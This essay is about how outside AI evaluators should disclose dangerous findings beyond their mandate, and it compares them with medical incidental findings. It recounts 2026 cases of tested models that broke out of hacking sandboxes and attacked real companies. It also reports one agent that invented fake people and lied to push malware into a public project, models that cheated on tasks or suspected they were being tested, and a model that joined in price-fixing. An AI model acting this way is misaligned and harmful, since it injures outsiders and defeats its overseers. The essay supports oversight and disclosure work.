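# What AI evaluators should do when they find dangerous capabilities or behavior outside their mandate

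## What an AI evaluator is hired to do, and what falls outside it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outside evaluators test a model before its release. The evaluators look for abilities that could lead to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. The evaluator and the company (the developer) agree beforehand on what the test will cover. Sometimes the evaluator finds something serious that nobody asked about. It then has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail, usually under a contract that limits what it may tell anyone.

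### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators identify a way the harm could happen, then design related tasks that they can safely set. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the larger teams doing this work, and its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its methods. The quickest is a set of questions, with another AI model grading the answers against expert-written marking schemes. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and works through a long task alone, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a piece of data hidden in a simulated computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model themselves. In a human uplift study, AISI compares how well people do a task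 with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. If the quick tests give a worrying result, AISI runs the slower ones, which can take several weeks.

Evaluators do much of this testing with the model's safeguards lowered. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, filters that block dangerous questions and answers. An evaluator who gets a refusal learns only that the safeguard worked that time, not what the model could do for someone who got past it. A developer may therefore supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, or switch the filters off. AISI considers such access essential, but it also wants the version the public will get, so that it can judge both the model's underlying ability and its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams working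 on cybersecurity and biology tested the company's models with and without safeguards.

An evaluator who accidentally finds a dangerous ability has to report which version of the model showed it. If the ability appeared in the helpful-only version alone, ordinary users cannot readily access it, but their safety then depends on safeguards that may fail.

Developers commission much of this work themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives three reasons for doing so: to confirm developers' own tests, to check their safety claims by different methods, and to bring in expertise they lack. The reason affects how much can fall outside the job, because an evaluator hired to rerun a developer's existing tests has a narrower task than one invited to use its own methods. European rules are adding another motive. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of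 Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, must obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

### What the two sides agree in advance

The mandate is the set of questions, systems, dates and methods that the evaluator and developer have agreed to cover in the evaluation. It has no standard form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that the two sides almost always negotiate a confidential contract for each engagement, and that regulators and the public rarely see its terms.

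An AI evaluator's mandate starts with the questions it is hired to answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts these into three kinds: whether a model can do something, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and how it compares with other models. OpenAI expressly leaves open how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A contract based on those three questions can easily leave deceptive behavior outside the evaluator's mandate.

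The agreement also has to specify the model version, since developers often alter their models, sometimes during a test. It must also state which systems the evaluator and the model may access. After models under test reached real systems on the internet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it and its testing partners agree on scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and whom to notify of an incident. This is a reasonable checklist for the mandate of a risky test. The review suggests that earlier agreements had left some of these points unclear.

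Evaluators also have limited time. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. An evaluator who notices something odd on the fourth day of five can record it but has little time to investigate it.

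Careful preparation also narrows an evaluation. To meet short deadlines, AISI writes its methods, and even the headline statements it expects to make, before it receives the model. This guards against sloppy work and against fitting the method to the result, but it leaves evaluators with no prepared test for an unexpected discovery and no place for it in the draft report.

Evaluators can still see much more than they have agreed to examine. Some receive internal documents about safeguards and earlier test results, or the model's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Deeper access makes evaluators more likely to learn something outside their mandate.

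### Four kinds of evaluator

A hired firm depends on the developer for income as well as access. Irregular, for example, is a commercial security firm that tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but a firm may still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" wherever auditors compete for work from the companies they examine, and cite the record of financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

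Some nonprofits take no fee but get privileged access to models. The best known is METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept model access and large amounts of free use, for its general research as well as for evaluations. METR still needs developers' goodwill. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the need for strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise, which gave participants a "silent exit option", and led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

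Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded and can draw on secret knowledge of threats that private evaluators lack. They still need the developer to provide an unreleased model and turn off its filters, and the developer can decline where testing is voluntary. An institute's duties may also conflict with the developer's interests. Before it was renamed in February 2025, AISI wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might affect national security.

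An independent researcher has access only to the public product, with no special confidentiality agreement and no fee. Safeguards hide what the model can really do, and usage limits may prevent the researcher from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable result. The researcher also needs the developer's tolerance, because testing safeguards can mean breaking the terms of use, and the company may respond by closing the account or suing. Independent researchers often have no negotiated mandate, and the nearest equivalent is a company's published rules for reporting problems. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, for example, accepts reports of attacks in which planted text takes over a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. A rarer but more damaging failure could fall outside that rule.

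### Four types of finding

An out-of-mandate finding is a serious capability, behavior, event or fact that the evaluator learns of although the engagement did not call for examining it. The four types look like this:

- A capability in another field: a team testing hacking skills might notice that the model also gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus.
- A behavior such as cheating or deception: METR set out to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, and discovered that the model had scored some successes by exploiting shortcuts.
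- An event in which the model affects real systems: an agent in an AISI hacking test tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes.
- A fact about the developer: a biologist testing a model might learn in passing that nobody at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

Whether such a discovery is out of mandate depends on what the engagement covers. In March 2026 METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That work was meant to find weak monitoring, whereas the biologist would come across it only by accident.

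A single discovery can also fall partly inside an evaluator's mandate and partly outside it. METR had to look for cheating to get its measurement right, and its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when it discounted the successes that involved cheating. Finding the cheating was part of the job, but a measurement of task length does not cover what the cheating implies about the model's conduct in a customer's systems. In the AISI case, the institute meant to test hacking ability, but the agent went after systems outside the test network.

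When dangerous behavior is still under way, the evaluator has to stop the model before investigating or reporting, because each further minute may do more damage. AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, although the activity had begun three days earlier. People outside the test may also need an immediate warning, since only the owner of an affected system can check it for damage.

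A developer cannot stop a dangerous capability as directly as it can stop an event. It can delay a release, tighten filters or retrain the model, but these measures take time and may only partly work. The evaluator is also less able to judge the finding, because it did not come to test that field. AISI interprets results by comparing the model with human experts, novices or other models, and a team outside its specialty will probably have none of these comparisons. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can overestimate dangerous capabilities as well as miss them. The case for pausing to confirm a finding is therefore stronger for a capability than for an event. Publicity also calls for more care, because an announcement could direct malicious users to an ability they had not known about.

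Cheating and deception raise doubts about everything else in the evaluation. If a model games its tests or deliberately does badly on them, the developer may be relying on false scores when it decides whether to release it. But behavior is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI models, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether its aims match its developer's) in 52% of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. Good behavior is weaker evidence if the model thinks it is being watched, and an evaluator without the traces would not have seen those signs. The sensible response to such a finding is to recheck results and ask for more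 access, both of which require the developer's cooperation.

Facts about the developer are awkward to report because the natural person to tell works for the organization at fault. A developer will usually want to hear that its model has attacked a stranger's website, but it may be much less glad to hear that its own monitoring is poor, and less willing to let others hear it. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that put cooperative relations with the developer at risk, because their future access depends on those relations. In a mild instance of this, METR left some unflattering claims out of its risk report because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. That rule is reasonable, but it affects out-of-mandate findings most, because they are by definition outside the core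 assessment and the evaluator has seldom had time to confirm them.

### Confidentiality and access

Developers share unreleased models with evaluators who promise to keep what they learn confidential. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), the organization sorts information into six levels of secrecy and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers on an evaluation may see the model's outputs. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on a company, and METR warns them that even confirming a lack of access to something can reveal confidential information.

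Under rules like these, a researcher who sees an alarming answer in an unfamiliar field cannot simply show it to a better-qualified colleague outside the project. Telling outsiders is even harder, because what an evaluator finds can be confidential as soon as they find it. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, its confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work based on it.

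Evaluators have good reasons to keep their work secret. Test records may contain instructions that would help an attacker, and AISI notes that evaluators' work can produce AI systems more dangerous than the ones they started with. If developers responded to an unwelcome disclosure by giving evaluators less access, more dangers would also go unnoticed, and the public would be worse off than if the disclosure had never been made.

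But the people whom a finding endangers are not parties to the contract. A volunteer who maintains public software, for example, may not know that a test took place. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, and their profession recognizes duties to investors and the public that override those to the client. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to accept a similar duty to AI users and the wider public. For now, evaluators' obligations come largely from contracts they negotiate individually with developers.

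## What tests turned up by accident in 2026

Between 16 July and 5 August 2026, the public learned that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had attacked real companies and people during hacking tests. The victims were not part of the tests and did not know about them. One test was OpenAI's, several ran in environments that the security firm Irregular had built, and one was AISI's. None was designed to find out whether a model would attack outsiders. For most of the cases, the organizations have since published enough information to show who noticed the activity, whom they told and how long it took.

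### Hugging Face finds an intruder

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in part of its production systems. In a notice that also appears as OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether the intruder had touched customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected.

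According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and targeted Hugging Face's database to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face published a notice about the incident on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine what the models had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. METR (2026) explains that these dates covered both the breach and the activity that led up to it, so the first signs of trouble may have appeared almost three weeks before Hugging Face's notice. The review did not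 cover OpenAI's own investigation process, so it did not assess how quickly the company had reacted.

More victims emerged a week after OpenAI's disclosure, according to press reports collected in the public AI Incident Database. Reuters reported on 28 July that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company. Wired reported that OpenAI had acknowledged intrusions into several other outside accounts and services.

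OpenAI was testing its own models, so no outside evaluator had to decide whether to disclose what it found. But OpenAI's disclosure prompted a competitor to check its own tests, and within days that check led to an outside evaluator.

### How one client's discovery reached the others

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking the records of its hacking tests to see whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It found suspicious records the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, all in Irregular's environments.

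The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact the internet was open to them, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The review found that the models had done the following:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
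- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for code in the Python language. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- A research model that Anthropic had not released scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

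The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone connected them with a test. PyPI's automatic defenses had removed the malicious package, but its victims could not tell from the removal where the package had come from. Irregular had not known its environment was open to the internet. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

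In this case the developer found a fault in the evaluator's environment and had to tell the evaluator, whereas usually the evaluator reports problems to the developer. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and contacted the three affected organizations the same day. It published its account on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach the third organization. It did not name the victims, and it withheld most of the test records to protect them. Publishing before every victim had heard was defensible because the victims were not named and others might have had the same problem without knowing it. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

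Anthropic could examine only its own models' records, but Irregular ran the same scenarios for competing developers and could check their records too. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet in its tests. One model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

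Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the attacks on the real company with the fictional target's name were connected. Models from several of the firm's clients had attacked the same web address, each mistaking it for part of the exercise. The owner of one poorly protected site had apparently suffered intrusions from more than one developer's model, which nobody could have learned from a single developer's records.

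An evaluator like Irregular holds confidential information from several clients. When Irregular warned OpenAI, it was acting on something it had learned from one of OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI wrote that Irregular had also told it about related incidents at other labs. Neither company has explained what Irregular could disclose about one client to another, or whether it had to ask first. Irregular now wants clearer ways for organizations to coordinate, and wants the parties to set up a framework for sharing evidence, such as test transcripts, before anything goes wrong. That seems right, since a firm that has to negotiate permission after finding a problem will take longer to warn its other clients.

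Meta's case reached the public through the press. On 5 August, Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company during testing with Irregular. One unnamed source said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach later that day and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a Reuters report carried by The News, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

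It is unknown whether Meta would have announced the breach without the leak. In a letter of 7 August, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked the company for a timeline of when it first detected the activity, contacted Irregular and told the victim, and asked whether it had notified any federal agency (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Her request suggests that Meta had not already made these dates public.

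Irregular had the widest view of the problem and published last, in August, after waiting for its clients to release their own accounts. An evaluator has good reason to wait, because even a count of incidents could expose a client that has not yet disclosed anything. But once all the clients had disclosed, confidentiality no longer explained why Irregular's account gave neither a total nor a date for any incident. Irregular also traced the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios.

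Security specialists interviewed for The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* made similar complaints. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a common cause are still separate incidents. He added, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The Record also criticized Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the victims. In the account on its website, Irregular does say that it made sure they were notified, but not when or by whom.

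Irregular gave some reasons for missing the attacks. The attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after a model had taken hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software raises alarms about actions the test allows. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that the firm should have solved such problems before selling its services. Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which left little time to read the records closely.

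In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic came across more test runs with internet access and found an incident its first search had missed. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic (2026) disclosed this fourth incident in a later assessment, which also revised its first explanation of the models' behavior and reported that Anthropic had notified everyone affected. The assessment also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.

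### The UK institute's incident

AISI discovered its incident independently, in its own tests. To compare a new simulated network with an existing one, it ran seven models on the two networks a total of 122 times. It wanted the models to work under conditions like a human attacker's, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond what it had allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

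The most serious incident was the attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Mythos 5 seems to have believed, wrongly, that the project was connected with its task. It invented several people, used some of them to vouch for the code, and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that an outsider grew suspicious, tried the code and posted a public warning that it was malware. The agent denied this and used a second false account to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the code.

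On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI ended the runs within an hour. The outsider had probably noticed the attack earlier, since the agent had time to argue back before the runs ended. But the outsider and the maintainer could only reject the code, and only AISI could tell them who had sent it and what else the agent had tried.

The alarm came from AISI's general monitoring, not from a system watching the evaluation as it ran. Staff spent the next hours and days reading through the full set of runs, partly with automated tools, to find out whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. AISI then told the affected parties in stages:

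- It told GitHub, the platform hosting the software project, before it published. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had dealt with.
- It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alarm.
- It published its account on 4 August. OpenAI published its own the same day.

AISI's post does not give the date when AISI told GitHub, Anthropic or the other people affected. Anthropic had a statement ready on the day of publication. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic looked forward to learning more from AISI while making its own inquiries. It evidently knew about the incident by then, but still had much to find out.

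AISI had already stopped the tests, so it had little need to tell the developers immediately in order to contain the attack. But the developers might still have used an early warning to check for the same behavior elsewhere. Anthropic's account of 30 July discussed Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package at length without mentioning that the same model had tried a similar attack in AISI's tests days earlier. Either Anthropic did not yet know, or it was leaving the announcement to AISI. If it did not know, it was interpreting the PyPI attack without highly relevant evidence. AISI could have prevented that with little effort by sending a brief private notice on 28 or 29 July and the details later.

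GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view, so AISI could not fully explain the model's actions to OpenAI without revealing something about a competitor's model. OpenAI's post refers only to "another lab", while AISI named both models. An evaluator that tests rival models side by side should settle in advance what it may tell each developer about the other.

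AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment in which the outsider tried its code. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. On 23 October, almost three months after the alarm, Anthropic and AISI (2026) published separate investigations into why the models had behaved as they did.

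### How long discovery and disclosure took

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Private notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Between 26 June and 13 July, including earlier related activity | Hugging Face, in mid-July | Hugging Face discovered the breach itself | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents in Irregular's environments | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July; one victim still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |
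| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environments | No date given | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI, 29 July; victims, no date given | 4 August |
| AISI's hacking tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July; an outsider probably earlier | GitHub before publication; OpenAI 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta's model in Irregular's environments | Not public by 7 August | Not public by 7 August | Not public by 7 August | 5 August, first in the press |
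| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, in August | Victims notified, no date given | September or October |

The longest delays were in discovering the incidents. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to discover the one from January. After identifying the first three, it contacted the victims within three days and published within six. AISI noticed its agents' activity after three days and published a week later. Better monitoring could have alerted the victims of Anthropic's tests months earlier, a much larger gain than the few days that faster publication could have saved.

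Publication helped uncover other cases. Hugging Face's notice preceded OpenAI's disclosure, which led Anthropic to review its tests, and Anthropic's call to Irregular came two days before Irregular's warning to OpenAI. The whole sequence took 13 days. It is unclear how long Anthropic's April incident would otherwise have stayed hidden, but neither Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Early disclosure is useful to other evaluators, which is a strong reason to disclose even when the facts are incomplete.

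Early accounts tend to be incomplete. Reports of further victims came a week after OpenAI's first disclosure. Anthropic missed an incident and later changed its mind about what the others meant. It blamed this partly on its haste to disclose the incidents. I take this as an argument for announcing the event first and explaining it once the evidence is in, rather than for waiting to disclose. The victims needed to know about the intrusions whatever the models' reasons were.

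These intervals are weak evidence about how evaluators behave in general. The handful of cases all come from one summer, when developers and evaluators knew that journalists and politicians were watching. Most of the dates come from the organizations whose tests went wrong, and Hugging Face is the only victim to have published its own account. Cases that nobody noticed, or that an organization kept to itself, are not included. AISI is still checking its past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed.

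The cases also don't show how often models do such things. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, and Anthropic's first review found intrusions in about 0.004%. But AISI had given every agent internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI also counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organizations.

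Almost all the evidence comes from hacking tests, where an attack leaves traces on networks and a victim may report it. If a model gave expert advice on growing a dangerous virus during a test of something else, there would be no intrusion for an outside company to detect, and the evaluator might be the only person who could notice.

In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and found reasons to justify it, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. Anthropic reported such behavior in its system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks. It now regards the price-fixing as a milder form of the biased reasoning it found in the summer's incidents, but its checks before release had not shown that the problem could become so severe.

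## How medicine decides which unexpected findings to report

Medical researchers have dealt with unexpected findings for much longer than AI evaluators have. In the summer of 2002, Sarah Hilgenberg, an incoming Stanford medical student, volunteered for a study that scanned people's brains during a memory task. The researchers phoned her later that day because her scan showed an abnormality. It was a malformed connection between arteries and veins in her brain, and surgeons removed it. The US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013) pairs her case with that of a woman who collapsed from drinking too much water during a marathon. The emergency team found a small brain tumor. She chose to have it monitored and had spent almost ten years watching it anxiously, although it might never harm her.

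Both discoveries were incidental findings, results that may matter to health but lie outside the purpose of the test. In 2013 the Presidential Commission knew of no US law that directly governed whether researchers should report them, and *Incidental findings on brain imaging and blood tests* notes that UK researchers had no legal duty to report them. Researchers have had to base their rules mainly on ethics.

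### Planning before the test

The Presidential Commission sorts medical results by what the tester was looking for and what people already knew the test could turn up. The last column of this table, which is not in the Commission's version, gives counterparts from AI evaluation.

| Type of finding | What happens | Medical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The tester looks for A and learns about A | A blood test shows whether a child is immune to chickenpox | A hacking test shows how well a model hacks |
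| Anticipatable incidental | The tester looks for A and learns B, a known by-product of the test | Tests on a kidney donor and recipient show that they are not related, as they had believed | A test of how long a task a model can complete shows that it cheats |
| Unanticipatable incidental | The tester looks for A and learns C, which nobody could have linked to the test at the time | A genetic testing company spots a health risk from a link that scientists discovered after the customer sent a sample | A coding test reveals a form of deception that no researcher has described |
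| Secondary | The tester looks for A and, on expert advice, also for D | A laboratory sequencing a patient's genes for one disease also checks for others on a recommended list | A team measuring hacking skill also checks every run for contact with real systems |
| Discovery | The tester looks for anything of interest | A whole-body "wellness scan" | Open-ended red teaming |

A finding is anticipatable if people know that the test can produce it, even if it is unlikely. By that standard, much of what surprised evaluators in 2026 was anticipatable. Anyone who gives a hacking agent internet access can foresee that it might attack the wrong computer. Evaluators can also foresee that a test might be badly sealed, as Irregular's was.

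The Presidential Commission wants researchers to plan for the findings they can anticipate before they enroll anyone. The written plan should cover which results they will disclose, how they will disclose them and what help they will offer afterward, such as a referral to a specialist. For findings nobody could foresee, researchers can still decide in advance how they will assess them and which experts they will consult. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, then has to approve these plans. A plan can also call for withholding some results. For example, many ethicists think that researchers who discover that a man is not a child's biological father should often not tell the family.

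Participants hear about the plan before they agree to take part, and they can say what they don't want to know. Researchers who could not in good conscience withhold a result that might save a life need not enroll someone who insists on not being told. The Commission's example is a genetic tendency to react dangerously to certain anesthetics, which is harmless if the patient's doctors know about it but may otherwise be fatal.

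An AI evaluator can use the same approach. Before signing a contract, it can ask the developer what will happen to a serious finding outside the mandate, and turn down the job if the developer would never let anyone else be told. The evaluator would lose some work, but it would avoid the risk of being sued for breaking the contract later.

The Commission also tells researchers to ask the review board what to do if they unexpectedly find something potentially lifesaving about a participant who had asked not to know. An AI evaluator whose only agreement is with the developer can ask only its own managers or the developer, and both have an interest in the answer. The evaluator and developer could copy the medical arrangement at little expense by naming an independent adviser in their contract.

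### Which results to return

In 1999 an earlier US bioethics commission said that researchers should give participants individual results only in exceptional cases, when a result was scientifically valid and confirmed, had significant implications for the participant's health, and concerned something doctors could treat or improve. *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues, 2008) kept the concern with validity and seriousness but relaxed the requirement that doctors be able to help.

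Under their procedure, a researcher who sees something suspicious first checks that the scan or sample belongs to the right person and that the equipment worked properly. If nobody on the team can interpret the result, the researcher shows it to a specialist without revealing whose it is. The specialist only has to confirm that the result is suspicious and probably matters, not make a diagnosis. How fast this has to happen depends on the test. An imaging team needs a specialist on call because a brain scan may show an aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that could burst. A genetics team can usually wait longer.

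The lead researcher then decides what to do, using three categories:

- Researchers should offer the result if it reveals a condition that is likely to be life-threatening, or a grave one that treatment could prevent or improve. Brain tumors and aneurysms belong here.
- They may offer it if the condition is serious and nothing can be done, but the participant would probably want to know. In 2008 this included a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.
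- They should not offer it if the condition is unlikely to be serious, or if nobody can tell whether it matters. A lung nodule smaller than 4 mm in a nonsmoker is an example.

Researchers normally don't tell participants results they have asked not to know. But if a result is both grave and treatable, Wolf and colleagues want researchers to ask again whether the participant wants to know, without revealing it. They also want researchers to tell the participant directly rather than through a family doctor, who would probably write the result into the medical record before the participant had any say.

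The hard cases are fatal, untreatable conditions. Under Wolf and colleagues' wording, researchers should offer such a result because people may want to plan their lives around it. The Presidential Commission describes a similar three-level scheme that puts Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, in the middle category, where telling the participant is optional. *The Right to Know* rejects medical benefit as the main test. It proposes that researchers report a finding to the extent that the participant can be expected to understand it, but concedes that this would be hard to put into practice.

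AI evaluators can readily adopt this checking procedure. If a team testing a model's hacking ability sees it give expert-looking advice about biological viruses, the team needs a biologist to check whether the advice is sound, and should arrange access to one before the test begins. Concealing the source is harder than with a brain scan, because the biologist may recognize the developer's model from its style or from the request. The developer would therefore have to agree to the consultation in advance.

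The medical rule for the third category, results of unknown importance, applies poorly to AI evaluation. Medical researchers withhold these results because they would worry the participant and perhaps lead to a risky follow-up procedure. A vague report about odd behavior takes up some of a developer's staff time, but the developer has the model, the training records and the engineers to investigate it, which the evaluator lacks. The evaluator should therefore tell the developer about many findings that medical researchers would withhold, provided that it says how unsure it is. Withholding makes more sense for public announcements, because the public can't investigate an ambiguous result and may take it for a confirmed danger.

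### Why a researcher owes anyone an answer

The main objection to a duty to report is that a researcher undertakes to answer a scientific question, whereas a doctor undertakes to act in the patient's interests. Research participants also accept some risk to benefit other people. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* lists related practical worries. Returning results costs money, may expose researchers to lawsuits, and may encourage the "therapeutic misconception", a participant's mistaken belief that the study exists to look after them. A developer could similarly argue that it hired an evaluator to measure hacking ability, not to protect the public.

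This objection does not defeat the ordinary duty to rescue, because that duty does not depend on anyone's job. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that if you can prevent something very bad by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to. Miller, Mello and Joffe, in *Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, say this arguably covers a researcher who spots a probable brain tumor, but they doubt that most incidental findings are serious, urgent and treatable enough to qualify. *A Just Standard* similarly points out that in brain imaging, both the diagnosis and the treatment options are often unclear.

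The duty to rescue also requires little when the danger is uncertain and the people involved are strangers. Miller and colleagues imagine a physician on the subway who notices a possibly cancerous patch on another passenger's skin. They think speaking up would be admirable but staying silent would not be wrong. In a survey in four European countries, only about a third of respondents approved of intervening in a very similar case.

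Miller and colleagues therefore look for a stronger duty, and find it in privileged access to private information. A professional who enters someone's private life with permission, and has the skill to recognize a problem they see there, has a duty to warn that person, even if the problem has nothing to do with the job. Their example is a plumber who is fixing a pipe in a basement and notices subtle signs of termites. The plumber is in the basement only by the owner's invitation and has no duty to care for the whole house, but it would still be wrong to leave without mentioning the termites. This answers the objection, since a plumber is even less of a carer than a medical researcher. Miller and colleagues add that a professional could not escape the duty by writing a refusal into the contract, although a client may choose not to be told.

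The philosopher Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky base the duty on what they call partial entrustment. People who join a study let researchers touch them, take samples and collect information that would otherwise be private. By asking for these permissions, a researcher accepts the information in trust and becomes responsible for responding to it properly. Richardson's *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations* illustrates this with a lawyer who learns that a man will lose his right to sue unless he files within three days. The lawyer doesn't have to tell him if he is a talkative stranger on a plane, but does if he has come to the lawyer's office as a possible client, even when turning down the case.

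Richardson accepts that researchers are scientists first, but replies that they experiment on human beings, whom nobody may treat merely as a means. In Benin, researchers testing microbicides found that a participant had an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. Their site could not provide the surgery, and they eventually paid for it at another clinic. Richardson imagines a team that has a surgeon and an operating room but refuses to help because it came to do research. That team would be treating the woman merely as a source of data.

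*Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* explains how Belsky and Richardson determine how much researchers owe participants under partial entrustment. They first ask whether a health problem falls within what the participant entrusted to the team. A malaria study, for example, would probably not be responsible for participants' dental problems. They then weigh how badly the person would fare without help, whether help is available elsewhere, how deep the relationship is, what gratitude the researchers owe, and how much of a burden helping would be. Miller and colleagues object that research does not aim to improve participants' health, so participants have not entrusted their health to it, even in part.

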